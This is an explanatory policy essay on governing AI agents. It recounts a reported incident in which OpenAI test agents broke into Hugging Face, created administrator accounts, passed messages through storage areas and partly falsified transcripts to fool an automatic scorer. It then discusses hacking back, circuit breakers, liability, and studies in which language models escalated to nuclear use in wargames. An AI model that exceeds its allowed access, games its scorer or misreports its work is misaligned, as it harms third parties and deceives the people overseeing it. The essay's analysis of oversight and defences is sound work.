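Hugging Face cut off the attack on its own systems but could not stop the agents' activity at OpenAI. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents were using for messages. OpenAI later began fully rebuilding the affected systems. It found and shut down one more version of the research model on 29 July. According to Information Age's *1,200 AI agents went rogue inside OpenAI*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has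 told developers they should always be able to "pull the plug" on autonomous agents immediately. OpenAI is now building tools to halt tests across the company by task or type of agent.

OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company designed the system after learning what to look for. Staff did receive the alert in June, and they let the test continue.

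AI helped to reveal the attack on Hugging Face, but too late to prevent a serious breach. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses language models to sort security alerts and connects related ones. According to noze, several security tools had raised alerts during the attack, but nobody had connected them or treated them as urgent enough. About 58 hours passed between the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's credentials and the intruders' last action. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a person within minutes on any day.

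AI was more useful after the attack. Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 actions, which a person would have needed nearly 300 hours to read at one minute per action. The company instead had AI agents reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys, which it says took hours instead of days. The agents also helped decode the attackers' files, in which a simple search had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

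Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models for this work, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. It advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before an attack.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. Hugging Face found that the only customer content they had opened was five datasets apparently connected to the hacking tests. It found no evidence that they had tampered with public models or datasets. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

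### Striking back

Passive defence takes place within the defender's own systems. A defender can also act outside them, for example by asking a hosting company to shut down an attacking machine. In a counterstrike, often called hacking back, the defender breaks into the attacker's machine to disable it or delete stolen data.

Hugging Face took at least one step in this direction. The agents had attacked from a machine belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes a technical summary in which Hugging Face says it recovered some of the agents' logs from that machine during its "counter-intervention". Those logs helped it reconstruct the attack. Wiping the machine would have harmed an innocent customer and destroyed evidence, and the agents at OpenAI could have found another machine.

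Supporters of hacking back argue that police often respond too slowly and that attackers will be more careful if victims can retaliate. This is reasonable when the attack is deliberate, but the threat of retaliation would not have deterred OpenAI, which did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The agents were trying to pass their tests, so a threat to damage OpenAI's systems might not have deterred them either.

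The attacker's identity is often uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* cites a Reuters report that it took about a week to identify the agents as the attackers. Hugging Face had good records but still seems to have misjudged the agents' main motive. It concluded that they wanted to steal the test's answers, while Wijk and colleagues found that they mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents also partly falsified about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. They were trying to fool the scorer, but similar tricks could lead a victim to blame the wrong party.

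Bruce Schneier, a security expert, thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. A laboratory accident might then have looked like an attack by a government.

A defender may also be too willing to strike back. Suppose a counterstrike prevents 100 in damage if it hits the attacker but causes 300 if it hits someone innocent. On average, it does more good than harm only if the defender is more than 75% sure of its target. But if the defender bears only 50 of the 300, it gains on average from striking whenever it is more than 33% sure. Making defenders pay for all the harm they cause would remove this incentive, if victims could identify them.

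Automatic counterstrikes are more dangerous because one mistake can trigger the next. Suppose two companies' systems contact each other 1,000 times a day, and each system mistakes one contact in 10,000 for an attack. Each system will then launch a mistaken counterstrike about every ten days. If the other system automatically strikes back, the two will fight even though neither company meant to attack. An outsider could start the same fight by attacking one company from a machine that belongs to the other.

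American law already restricts hacking back. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids access to other people's computers without permission and has no general exception for victims. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the same law. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in Congress in 2017 and again in 2019 but never passed, would have let victims enter an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or disrupt a continuing attack. Victims would have had to notify the FBI first, and could not have destroyed other people's data or created a threat to public safety.

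These limits would prevent some of the worst mistakes, but a victim could still enter the wrong computer. Asking the host to trace and suspend the account is usually safer, because the host can check its own records before acting. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026), OpenAI connects some alerts to limited automatic actions within its own systems but leaves decisions with serious consequences to people. Defenders could likewise let software take reversible steps on their own machines but require a person to approve any counteraction that affects someone else's.

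### Circuit breakers and the Flash Crash

Sometimes the best response is to stop everyone without first deciding who is at fault. A circuit breaker does this automatically when some measurement passes a set limit. Stock exchanges have used them for decades, and the flash crash of 6 May 2010 showed how much their effectiveness depends on where the limits are set.

That afternoon, a large investment firm began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, tied to an index of American shares. In a joint report that September, the two US market regulators explained that the firm's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the firm's program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. In one 14-second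 period, high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more.

The futures exchange's circuit breaker then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price of the contracts began to recover. But many individual shares kept falling because their usual buyers had withdrawn. Some sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

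Researchers still disagree about how much blame the firm deserves. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, alleging that his fake orders had contributed to the crash. But several programs clearly made the crash worse by responding to one another, which could happen without any of their owners wanting a crash.

The market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger that day because they required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones index, which fell by a little over 9%. In June 2010, regulators introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. From 2013, a new system blocked trades outside a band around a share's recent average price, and paused trading in the share if its price stayed at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. Regulators also lowered the market-wide limits to falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in a broader index, the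 S&P 500.

A server could apply the idea behind the price bands to agents by refusing an unusually large deletion while letting other work continue, and halting everything only if such requests persisted. An exchange controls all the trading on its own market, but a server's circuit breaker stops only what happens on that server. The futures exchange's pause did not stop shares from falling elsewhere, and Hugging Face could not halt the agents at OpenAI.

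OpenAI has adopted a slower kind of circuit breaker for its tests. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the approach of 27 June, when the test continued despite uncertainty about what the agents were doing. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert. Thirty minutes may still be too long for a fast attack, so software could pause the agents first and let staff restart them after checking.

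### Choosing the threshold

Lowering a circuit breaker's threshold limits the damage done before it trips, but also interrupts more honest work. Suppose a shared server halts all agents when they delete too many files within ten minutes. Each false halt costs $500 in lost work, and each file lost in an attack costs $50. There are four attacks a year, and each destroys files quickly until the threshold is reached.

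| Deletions that trigger a halt | False halts a year | Yearly cost of false halts | Yearly cost of attacks | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 200 | $100,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| 300 | 40 | $20,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | $2,000 | $200,000 | $202,000 |

The middle threshold is best here. If attacks came only once every four years, a threshold of 1,000 would be best, because preventing false halts would matter more. But if the server stopped only deletions and let other work continue, a false halt might cost $50 instead of $500, and the lowest threshold would be best, at a total of $30,000 a year. Making halts less disruptive therefore lets a company stop attacks earlier.

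Markets have had trouble with circuit breakers that trip too often. On 24 August 2015, the American system for individual securities paused trading 1,278 times. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall in its main share index and ended trading for the day after a 7% fall. On the system's fourth day, the market closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the system. Many observers thought traders had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them. Agents that can see a circuit breaker about to trip might similarly rush to delete a rival's work or lock it out.

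A patient attacker can avoid triggering the breaker. If it trips at 300 deletions in ten minutes, an agent could still delete 250 every ten minutes, or 36,000 a day. A second limit, on daily deletions, would catch this. An attacker might also trip the breaker to stop a competitor's work, so the platform should be able to restart unaffected agents quickly and investigate who caused the halt.

### Whether AI currently favours attackers or defenders

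OpenAI argues that wide access to capable models could favour defenders by making flaws faster and easier to find and fix. Its own security team uses AI to sort almost all alerts before a person sees them. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had one of the company's products check his personal website. The product found 13 security problems in about 15 minutes and spent another hour addressing them. Hugging Face's quick reconstruction of the attack also supports this view.

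But even in Brockman's example, fixing the problems took about four times as long as finding them. A large company would usually also have to check that the fixes did not break anything. Attackers need only one usable flaw, and agents can test thousands of possibilities. Hugging Face, as quoted by noze, concludes that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

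Access to models may also favour attackers. The commercial models that refused to help Hugging Face could not distinguish its investigators from criminals, while the attacking agents ran without the usual safeguards. OpenAI has tried to reduce this disadvantage by giving trusted defenders early access to some of its models' hacking abilities. But it says that models anyone can download are only a few months behind the leading ones. Attackers can use those models, although one also allowed Hugging Face to continue its investigation.

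The July attack doesn't settle the question. It involved an unreleased model that ordinary criminals did not have, and two companies with far more AI expertise than most victims. OpenAI expects criminals to use similar groups of agents soon, but it also sells AI for defence. The clearest gain for defenders came after the intrusion, when AI saved days of analysis, but by then the attackers had spent more than two days inside Hugging Face's systems. Better evidence would compare how long attackers take to exploit a new flaw with how long defenders take to repair it, including at hospitals and small businesses that cannot run a large model on their own machines.

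## Dividing duties among developers, deployers and regulators

Suppose two manufacturers each use an AI agent to buy bearings from the same supplier. Each agent is told to buy 500 bearings as cheaply as possible by Friday, but the supplier has only 800. As stock runs down, each agent checks prices and tries to reserve bearings more and more often to keep up with the other. The supplier's ordering system can handle 100 requests a second. Each agent ends up sending 60 a second, which would be harmless on its own, but together they crash the system for a day and cost the supplier $120,000 in lost orders.

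Neither agent disobeyed its instructions, and nobody was in charge of both. Each manufacturer was a deployer, meaning it put an agent to work, and could have stopped only its own agent. The developers of the underlying models could have trained them to back off from a busy system, but couldn't see what was happening at this supplier. A regulator could have set rules for everyone, but would probably have heard of the problem only after the crash.

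### Three tiers of control

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, an August 2026 report by the research organisation Gradient Institute for the Australian government, sorts deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules. In open environments, no authority covers everyone. The tier depends on where an organisation chooses to use its agents, not on how capable they are.

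| | Singular governance | Federated governance | Open environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main measures | Testing the whole system, full logs, fixed message formats, shutdown of an agent and its helpers | Joint testing, shared identities and logs, usage limits, dispute procedures | Narrow tasks and permissions, or dealing only with agents that follow voluntary standards |
| Who can act | The deployer | Each deployer for its own agents, and the participants or platform for the rest | Each deployer for its own agents, and volunteers who build shared services |
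| Main gap | No reliable way to test whole systems before use | Incompatible standards and few places for joint tests | Nobody who can identify, watch or halt all the agents |

If the two buyers and the supplier were departments of one company, that company would hold all the logs, could stop both agents and would bear the loss itself. It could also have tested the agents together, which would have been necessary because each would have passed a test on its own. But even complete logs might not show who was at fault, because no single step caused the crash, a problem the institute calls "diffuse causation".

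A company in this position still has trouble deciding whether an agent is safe to use. Risk assessors normally list everything a new system will do before approving it, but they cannot do this for a general-purpose agent. Many agents therefore never get beyond trials, or the company narrows their tasks until assessors can approve them. The company could instead approve an agent's plans rather than the agent itself, or widen its duties gradually, as with an apprentice, although an agent cannot be held accountable for its mistakes as an apprentice can.

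Companies can also misjudge which tier they are in. If a company builds a customer-service agent for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the company no longer controls every agent in the conversation.

Suppose the manufacturers and the supplier trade through an online marketplace. Each manufacturer holds its own agent's logs, and the marketplace can record every request. The marketplace could have slowed or suspended both agents before the crash, and its terms could specify who pays. It could also require each company to sign its own part of a shared log, so that no one could later alter the record unnoticed. Any limit on requests would have to apply to both manufacturers, because a manufacturer that restrained only its own agent would lose the bearings to the other.

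Companies that trade with one another also can no longer correct mistakes on their own. In one of the institute's examples, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, then realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit, and the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A second check before the purchase would have prevented this, and a cooling-off period would have given the company time to cancel.

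In an open environment, such as the supplier's public website, the supplier's log would show the flood of requests but perhaps not who sent them. The manufacturers' logs would show why the agents sent the requests, but the manufacturers might not know about the crash. The supplier could block traffic and each manufacturer could stop its own agent, but nobody could order both agents to stop.

Some shared services for open environments already exist. Since January 2026, Mastercard's Agent Pay has let some Australian cardholders authorise an agent to shop for them, and the shop and the banks can see that an agent made the purchase. But no widely trusted body issues identities to agents in general, and no one can halt a failure that spreads across several platforms. A platform operator that tried might not have legal protection if honest businesses lost money during the halt.

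*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the gaps that neither companies nor voluntary groups can close, but it makes no policy recommendations and leaves regulators and legal scholars to decide whether new law should fill them. It does not cover conflicts between two consumers' personal agents, where no organisation governs either side.

### Who should do what

In 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution held a workshop on governing interactions between agents. The foundation's *New Memo* summarises five areas for action from the workshop: identify agents, evaluate how they behave together, monitor them and contain trouble automatically, report incidents early, and give companies incentives to behave responsibly. The summary does not assign these tasks to anyone. A week later, the foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), the programme for a seminar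 on the memo, still listed who should be responsible as a question for discussion.

Hammond and colleagues group their recommendations under evaluation, mitigation and collaboration. Evaluation includes new tests and simulations, and studies of how well these match real use. Mitigation covers technical work, such as developing secure ways for agents to interact. Collaboration means drawing on other fields, for example to learn from financial regulation or to work out who is legally responsible for harm that no single system caused. The recommendations are grouped by kind of work rather than by who should do it, but Hammond and colleagues name parties for several tasks in their chapter on governance.

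The table takes the memo's five areas and shows whom the other two works name for each.

| Area in the memo | *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* | Hammond and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | The deployer or the shared framework; nobody yet in open environments | No particular party |
| Evaluate | The deployer, or the participants jointly | Developers together, possibly with governments as organisers |
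| Monitor | The deployer or the platform; nobody yet in open environments | Private companies, possibly with government support |
| Report | Participants, if their agreement requires it | Companies and government AI safety institutes |
| Incentivise | Participants, through their agreement | Regulators, who could make deployers answer for insecure systems |

All three works call for testing agents together and for ways to trace them and monitor them as a group. They differ mainly in where they recommend intervening. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* is most useful to a company about to deploy an agent. Hammond and colleagues also consider earlier stages, suggesting that development standards could warn against training that rewards deception. They want public records of which systems depend on the same models and data, because a flaw in a shared model or dataset could affect many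 agents at once. The memo focuses more on financial incentives, including insurance and the standards that large customers set for their suppliers. An insurer could, for example, charge a manufacturer less if its agent slows down when another company's system is overloaded.

A sensible division would give each task to a party with the information and power to do it. Developers can test their models alongside other agents and correct bad behavior for every customer at once. Deployers know what they told their agents to do, so they should set limits, keep logs and have someone on call who can stop the agents. Platforms see traffic from many companies and can limit its total volume. Regulators are most useful for requiring things that companies have little commercial reason to do, such as disclosing failures that others could learn from.

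Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) suggest that developers should also be required to publish a regular "model deployment card" about how their models behave after release. The card could cover cheating, attempts to escape controls and attempts to collude with other agents. They argue that the cards need not be much work because developers already have most of this data. If models often flooded busy systems with requests, both manufacturers might have learned of it from such a card.

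### Who pays for the crash

The supplier's best hope of recovering its $120,000 is a contract. If the manufacturers had agreed to pay for any harm their agents caused, the supplier would not have to prove that anyone was careless.

Without such a contract, the supplier would usually have to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Hammond and colleagues point out that if neither the developer nor the user of an agent intended the harm or should have expected it, both may escape liability. Courts have decided few cases about what developers and users of AI agents should expect. In many countries, courts also restrict negligence claims for lost income where there was no injury or physical damage, so the supplier might recover nothing.

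Each manufacturer may also blame the other. Neither agent's 60 requests a second would have crashed the system alone, so both agents were necessary causes. If each had sent 120, either manufacturer could argue that the system would have crashed without its agent, although courts often hold both parties responsible in such cases.

Suppose a court finds both manufacturers liable and equally to blame. Under joint and several liability, the supplier can collect the full $120,000 from either one, which can then claim half from the other. If one manufacturer is bankrupt, the other bears the whole loss, whereas the supplier would recover only $60,000 if each manufacturer owed just its own share. Hammond and colleagues think this doctrine could help courts deal with harm that involves several agents. But it applies only once the court has found each party liable, so it does not help a victim when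 everybody took reasonable care.

One solution is to assign responsibility in advance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* reports that some participants in a workshop on agents doubted that current law could deal with all the harms agents may cause. The group saw value in strict liability, under which a party pays for harm even if it was careful. The law could hold different parties responsible for configuring the model, connecting it to tools and deploying it. Each could then take precautions and include the risk in its prices.

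A rule that always made the manufacturers pay would leave a supplier that expected full compensation with no financial reason to prevent such crashes. Suppose the supplier could prevent them by spending $1,000 a year on a system that limits each customer's requests. Without the system, there is a 5% chance of a crash each year, and the average loss is $6,000 a year. If the law cut the supplier's compensation by 30% for lacking basic protection, the supplier would bear an average of $1,800 a year, so it would save money by buying the system.

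Some legislators have proposed making agents answerable through companies that people would own but only agents would run. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering such a bill and that Delaware has introduced a similar proposal. A supplier could sue such a company, but a manufacturer could also use one to avoid paying the supplier. If the company had only $5,000, the supplier might recover no more than that. Hadfield and colleagues note that existing law can hold people and ordinary companies accountable for what agents do, without giving agents any rights.

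### What existing law covers

As of October 2026, the main laws on AI deal with individual systems and the companies behind them. They contain little about interaction between agents with different owners.

The EU AI Act covers AI agents that meet its definition of an AI system, although it does not mention agents specifically. Its most detailed duties concern high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. High-risk systems must record events automatically and withstand errors that arise from interaction with other systems. Deployers must monitor them, keep the logs for at least six months and suspend a system that presents a serious risk. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. An ordinary purchasing agent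 probably would not count as high-risk even then.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a duty under the EU's AI Act to assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers lists conflict with other AI systems among the model tendencies they should consider. However, each developer considers this only when assessing its own model, and the code doesn't cover how two deployers should keep their agents from clashing.

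The Act imposes fines but does not settle who must compensate victims. By 9 December 2026, EU member states must adopt new product liability rules that treat software as a product and make its manufacturer pay for harm from defects, even without proof of carelessness. Courts applying these rules must consider how other connected products could foreseeably affect the software. But only individuals can claim under the rules, so the supplier could not. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

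In the United States, the supplier would rely mainly on state law. Most states have long recognised contracts that two electronic agents make without any person reviewing the terms, so the law covers this kind of interaction. Since January 2026, California has also barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The manufacturers could still argue that they could not have foreseen the crash.

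Official guidance has also concentrated on single agents. For advice on making one agent safe, the Australian government's summary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* refers readers to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate helped to write. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* goes further, with a companion report on agents whose ten principles include "multi-agent stability", traceable identity and the ability to interrupt an agent. AIUC-1, a voluntary standard for agents, requires companies to log the full chain of agents' actions, but discusses shared logs only within one organisation.

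International rules have a similar gap. In *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* (Tech Policy Press), Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz argued that new versions of the Council of Europe's AI treaty would need to develop principles for systems with many agents.

None of the laws described here requires the two manufacturers to test their agents together, combine their logs or arrange a way to stop both agents. For now, those duties exist only if the companies agree to them or a marketplace imposes them.

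### Objections to new duties

Joint testing is expensive because it takes many runs, and human approval slows agents down. Companies can reserve both for large or irreversible actions, and some useful measures, such as request limits, cost little. The harder problem is that the manufacturers would pay for the tests while the supplier got much of the benefit. That is a good reason to have common rules, but not to test every minor purchase.

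Competitors or governments could use shared logs to spy on what each manufacturer buys. Hammond and colleagues warn that more monitoring of agents could intrude on the privacy of the people those agents serve. Like Chan and colleagues, Hadfield and colleagues would have a trusted intermediary hold sensitive records. They also want limits on what identity systems collect, and admit that ordinary people may have to prove that they are not agents. Not collecting the data at all is safer still. For example, a marketplace can count each company's requests without keeping the details of every order.

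New duties could also strengthen large companies. If compliance cost every company $200,000 a year, it would take 20% of revenue at a company with sales of $1 million, but only 0.02% at one with sales of $1 billion. Large technology companies may also promote identity systems that work best with their own products. Hammond and colleagues recommend minimum standards that let different companies' systems work together, so that customers can switch. Free public services would help too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of Let's Encrypt, which made secure websites much easier to set up by issuing free certificates automatically, but no organisation has the authority and money to do the same for agents. Small companies could have less paperwork, but they should not be exempt from the basic limits, because their agents can crash a supplier's system as easily as a large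 company's can.

Critics can argue that it is too early to write rules. Researchers are still working out how conflicts between agents develop, and a law designed for today's agents could soon be obsolete. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns, however, that shared safeguards will be much harder to add once large numbers of agents depend on systems built without them.

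Legislators can respond to both concerns by separating lasting duties from technical details. Companies will probably always need to keep records, name someone responsible for each agent and be able to stop it, so these duties could go into law now. Request limits and test methods will change, so they belong in standards that regulators can revise quickly. The law would then require each manufacturer to be able to stop its purchasing agent at once, while the marketplace would set the limit on requests per second.

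## Preventing clashes between states' AI systems

The two manufacturers that crashed a supplier's system could have traded through a marketplace with the power to suspend their agents, but no outside authority can shut down a state's agents. The International Court of Justice can rule on a dispute only if both states accept its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States, China and Russia can each veto them.

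As in Fearon's model, secrecy makes fights more likely. A state that reveals how its hacking agents work helps rivals block them, so it has good reason to hide what the agents can do, or even that they exist. This secrecy rules out most of the joint testing and shared logs that could work for companies. Governments also keep secrets from their own staff, so the diplomats who would have to calm a crisis may not know what their country's agents have been doing.

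States can also answer a cyberattack with missiles. A clash between agents that would cost two companies some money could therefore start a war.

### A conflict that nobody ordered

Vincent Boulanin and two colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describe how two states' cyber agents, one attacking networks and the other defending them, could drift into conflict. The attacker learns that more aggressive attacks get it further into a network, and the defender learns that active defence works better than passive. Without human oversight and procedures for managing escalation, both sides could end up launching cyberattacks with real-world consequences.

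Suppose state A's agent is rewarded for every machine it enters in state B, and B's agent is rewarded for every machine it keeps secure. A's agent finds that it gets further if it disables B's alarms first. B's agent finds that repairing a machine keeps the intruder out for a day, while breaking into the server behind the attack keeps it out for a week. B's agent therefore starts attacking servers in A. One of these servers also schedules the cranes at a commercial port, and the attack shuts the port down.

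A's officials see an attack on a civilian port. They may not know that their own agent was using the server, because the agency that runs the agent keeps its operations secret. B's officials see only that their agent has stopped an intruder. If A's agent disables a port in B, each government will think the other attacked civilians without cause, even though neither ordered an attack.

This scenario is hypothetical, and states publish little about how much freedom they give their cyber agents. But agents have already acted across borders without orders. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Because Australia and the United States are allies, it is easier to believe that such a breach was an accident.

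### Simulated crises

Rivera and others (2024) tested how language models behave when they run simulated countries. In each game, one model controlled eight nations for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace negotiations to nuclear attack (Elbaum and Panter, 2025, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*). All five models escalated at first, even from a neutral start, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained with human feedback, escalated most. All five models are long out of date.

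In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention, which could be a bluff, and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

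The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation. Tactical nuclear weapons are for use on or near a battlefield, while strategic ones can destroy cities and forces in an enemy's homeland.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
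| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played a side only 14 times, so the 7% represents a single game. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2's two all-out wars resulted from the accident rule, although it had already chosen extreme actions in both cases.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline. Payne notes that the deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

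Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked AI models for advice on single decisions instead of running whole games. They made 9,514 questions from 151 scenarios by varying the wording and the country that the model advised, and put each question to eight models five times. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers.

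The same model often gave different advice when the researchers repeated a question. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know whether another run would give a different kind of answer. The models recommended nuclear options 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy rather than bias.

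The language of the question can affect what a model recommends. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), researchers gave nine models a game between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. They scripted the first nine rounds and let each model choose only the last move, so that nothing except the language varied. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

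### What a game without real stakes can show

Such experiments can show how a model's choices change when researchers change one thing, and researchers can repeat them thousands of times, which they could not do with presidents. But the results don't show how often AI would cause a nuclear war, because nobody dies when a model launches a missile in a game, and the model may treat winning as its only task.

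In the language experiment, several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A model that launches a strike in a game might therefore refuse in a real crisis, although an official who wanted an answer could describe the crisis as a game.

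Human players face no real danger in a wargame either, but Rautenbach argues that they behave more like their real counterparts than survey respondents do. An article in War on the Rocks adds that players know their institutions, bring attitudes to risk shaped by their careers, and can explain their reasoning afterwards. These arguments are much weaker for a language model, which has had no career and whose explanation may not describe the real cause of its choice.

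Comparisons with people would make the results easier to interpret, but Payne's games and the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues had no human players. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), researchers put 107 national security experts and a group of language models through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, but those models are old too. League and Dawson argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate.

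### Advice that might calm a crisis

Payne points out that no government is handing nuclear authority to machines, according to Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation*. Governments are more likely to ask models for advice, and some evidence suggests that users can make that advice less aggressive.

Elbaum and Panter repeated a version of the eight-nation game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. When they told it to think privately about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. The number of nuclear actions across ten games fell from about six to none. Making the model's output less random also cut the score by up to 48%, while adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%.

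These are large effects for such simple changes, but ten games with one model are too few to show that nuclear use would stay at zero. Tension still rose during the games. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the nations achieved their other goals, and a government would not keep an adviser that prevented war by conceding everything. Every nation in the game had the same instruction, so the experiment does not show how a restrained adviser would fare against an aggressive one.

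AI may also help by suggesting options that people overlook. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a simulated crisis over Taiwan in which a team of AI advisers proposed plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid, among many other measures, while the human team focused on what it considered most urgent. A longer list of options could reveal a peaceful way to end the crisis, but it could also distract leaders who have little time.

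A test's answer options can also make models look more hostile than they are. Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "none of the above" added. On arms control, where the only options had been to cooperate or refuse, models chose "none of the above" in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions.

None of these experiments measured whether human leaders became calmer after receiving AI advice. Researchers could test this by giving some teams of officials an AI adviser and others only human staff, then comparing how far the two groups escalated.

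### Human control of nuclear decisions

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

Rivals can't easily check these promises. A satellite photograph of a missile base does not show whether a person or a program gives the order to fire. No nuclear power is likely to let foreign inspectors read its launch software, because they might find a way to disable it. States could make their promises somewhat more believable by publishing their procedures, or by showing one another drills in which two officers must act before a launch. But a state that held such drills could still have an automatic system elsewhere.

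A state may also benefit if its rivals doubt that people fully control its automated systems. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because people then have less control. But as with other binding threats, less control also makes a mistake harder to stop.

Human control means little if officers approve whatever a model recommends. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and concluded that training can reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. It warns that procedures could still do harm if they tell staff to trust AI more than its accuracy warrants. A government could test its officers by slipping wrong advice into exercises and recording how often they reject it.

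### Limits on automated retaliation

Human control of nuclear weapons would not stop cyber agents or drones from starting a crisis. An automated exchange grows if each reply is larger than the attack before it, and dies out if each is smaller. Suppose two states' systems reply to each other every ten minutes, and officials need three hours to understand what is happening. By then the systems will have sent 18 replies. The table shows the size of the last reply relative to the original attack.

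| Size of each reply, compared with the damage the system thinks it suffered | If both systems measure damage correctly | If both overestimate damage by 25% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 120% | 27 times as large | about 1,500 times as large |
| 90% | 15% as large | 8 times as large |
| 50% | almost nothing | almost nothing |

Real attacks would reach some limit long before growing 1,500-fold. But the middle row shows why a rule against hitting back harder may not be enough. Systems set to reply with slightly less force would still escalate, because each would overestimate the size of the other's attack. Limiting replies to half the apparent damage would prevent escalation as long as both systems overestimated the damage by less than 100%.

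A simpler rule, suggested earlier for companies, is that a person must approve any action on someone else's network. It would have prevented B's agent from disabling the port in A.

Inspections could not verify compliance with such a rule for long, because a state could replace the approved program within minutes of the inspectors leaving. The timing of counterattacks would be a better check. If states agreed to wait at least six hours before retaliating, a counterattack that arrived within seconds would be evidence of a breach. The victim would still need to know who had attacked and what had provoked the attack. A slow reply would not prove that a person had approved it, because a program could also be set to wait six hours.

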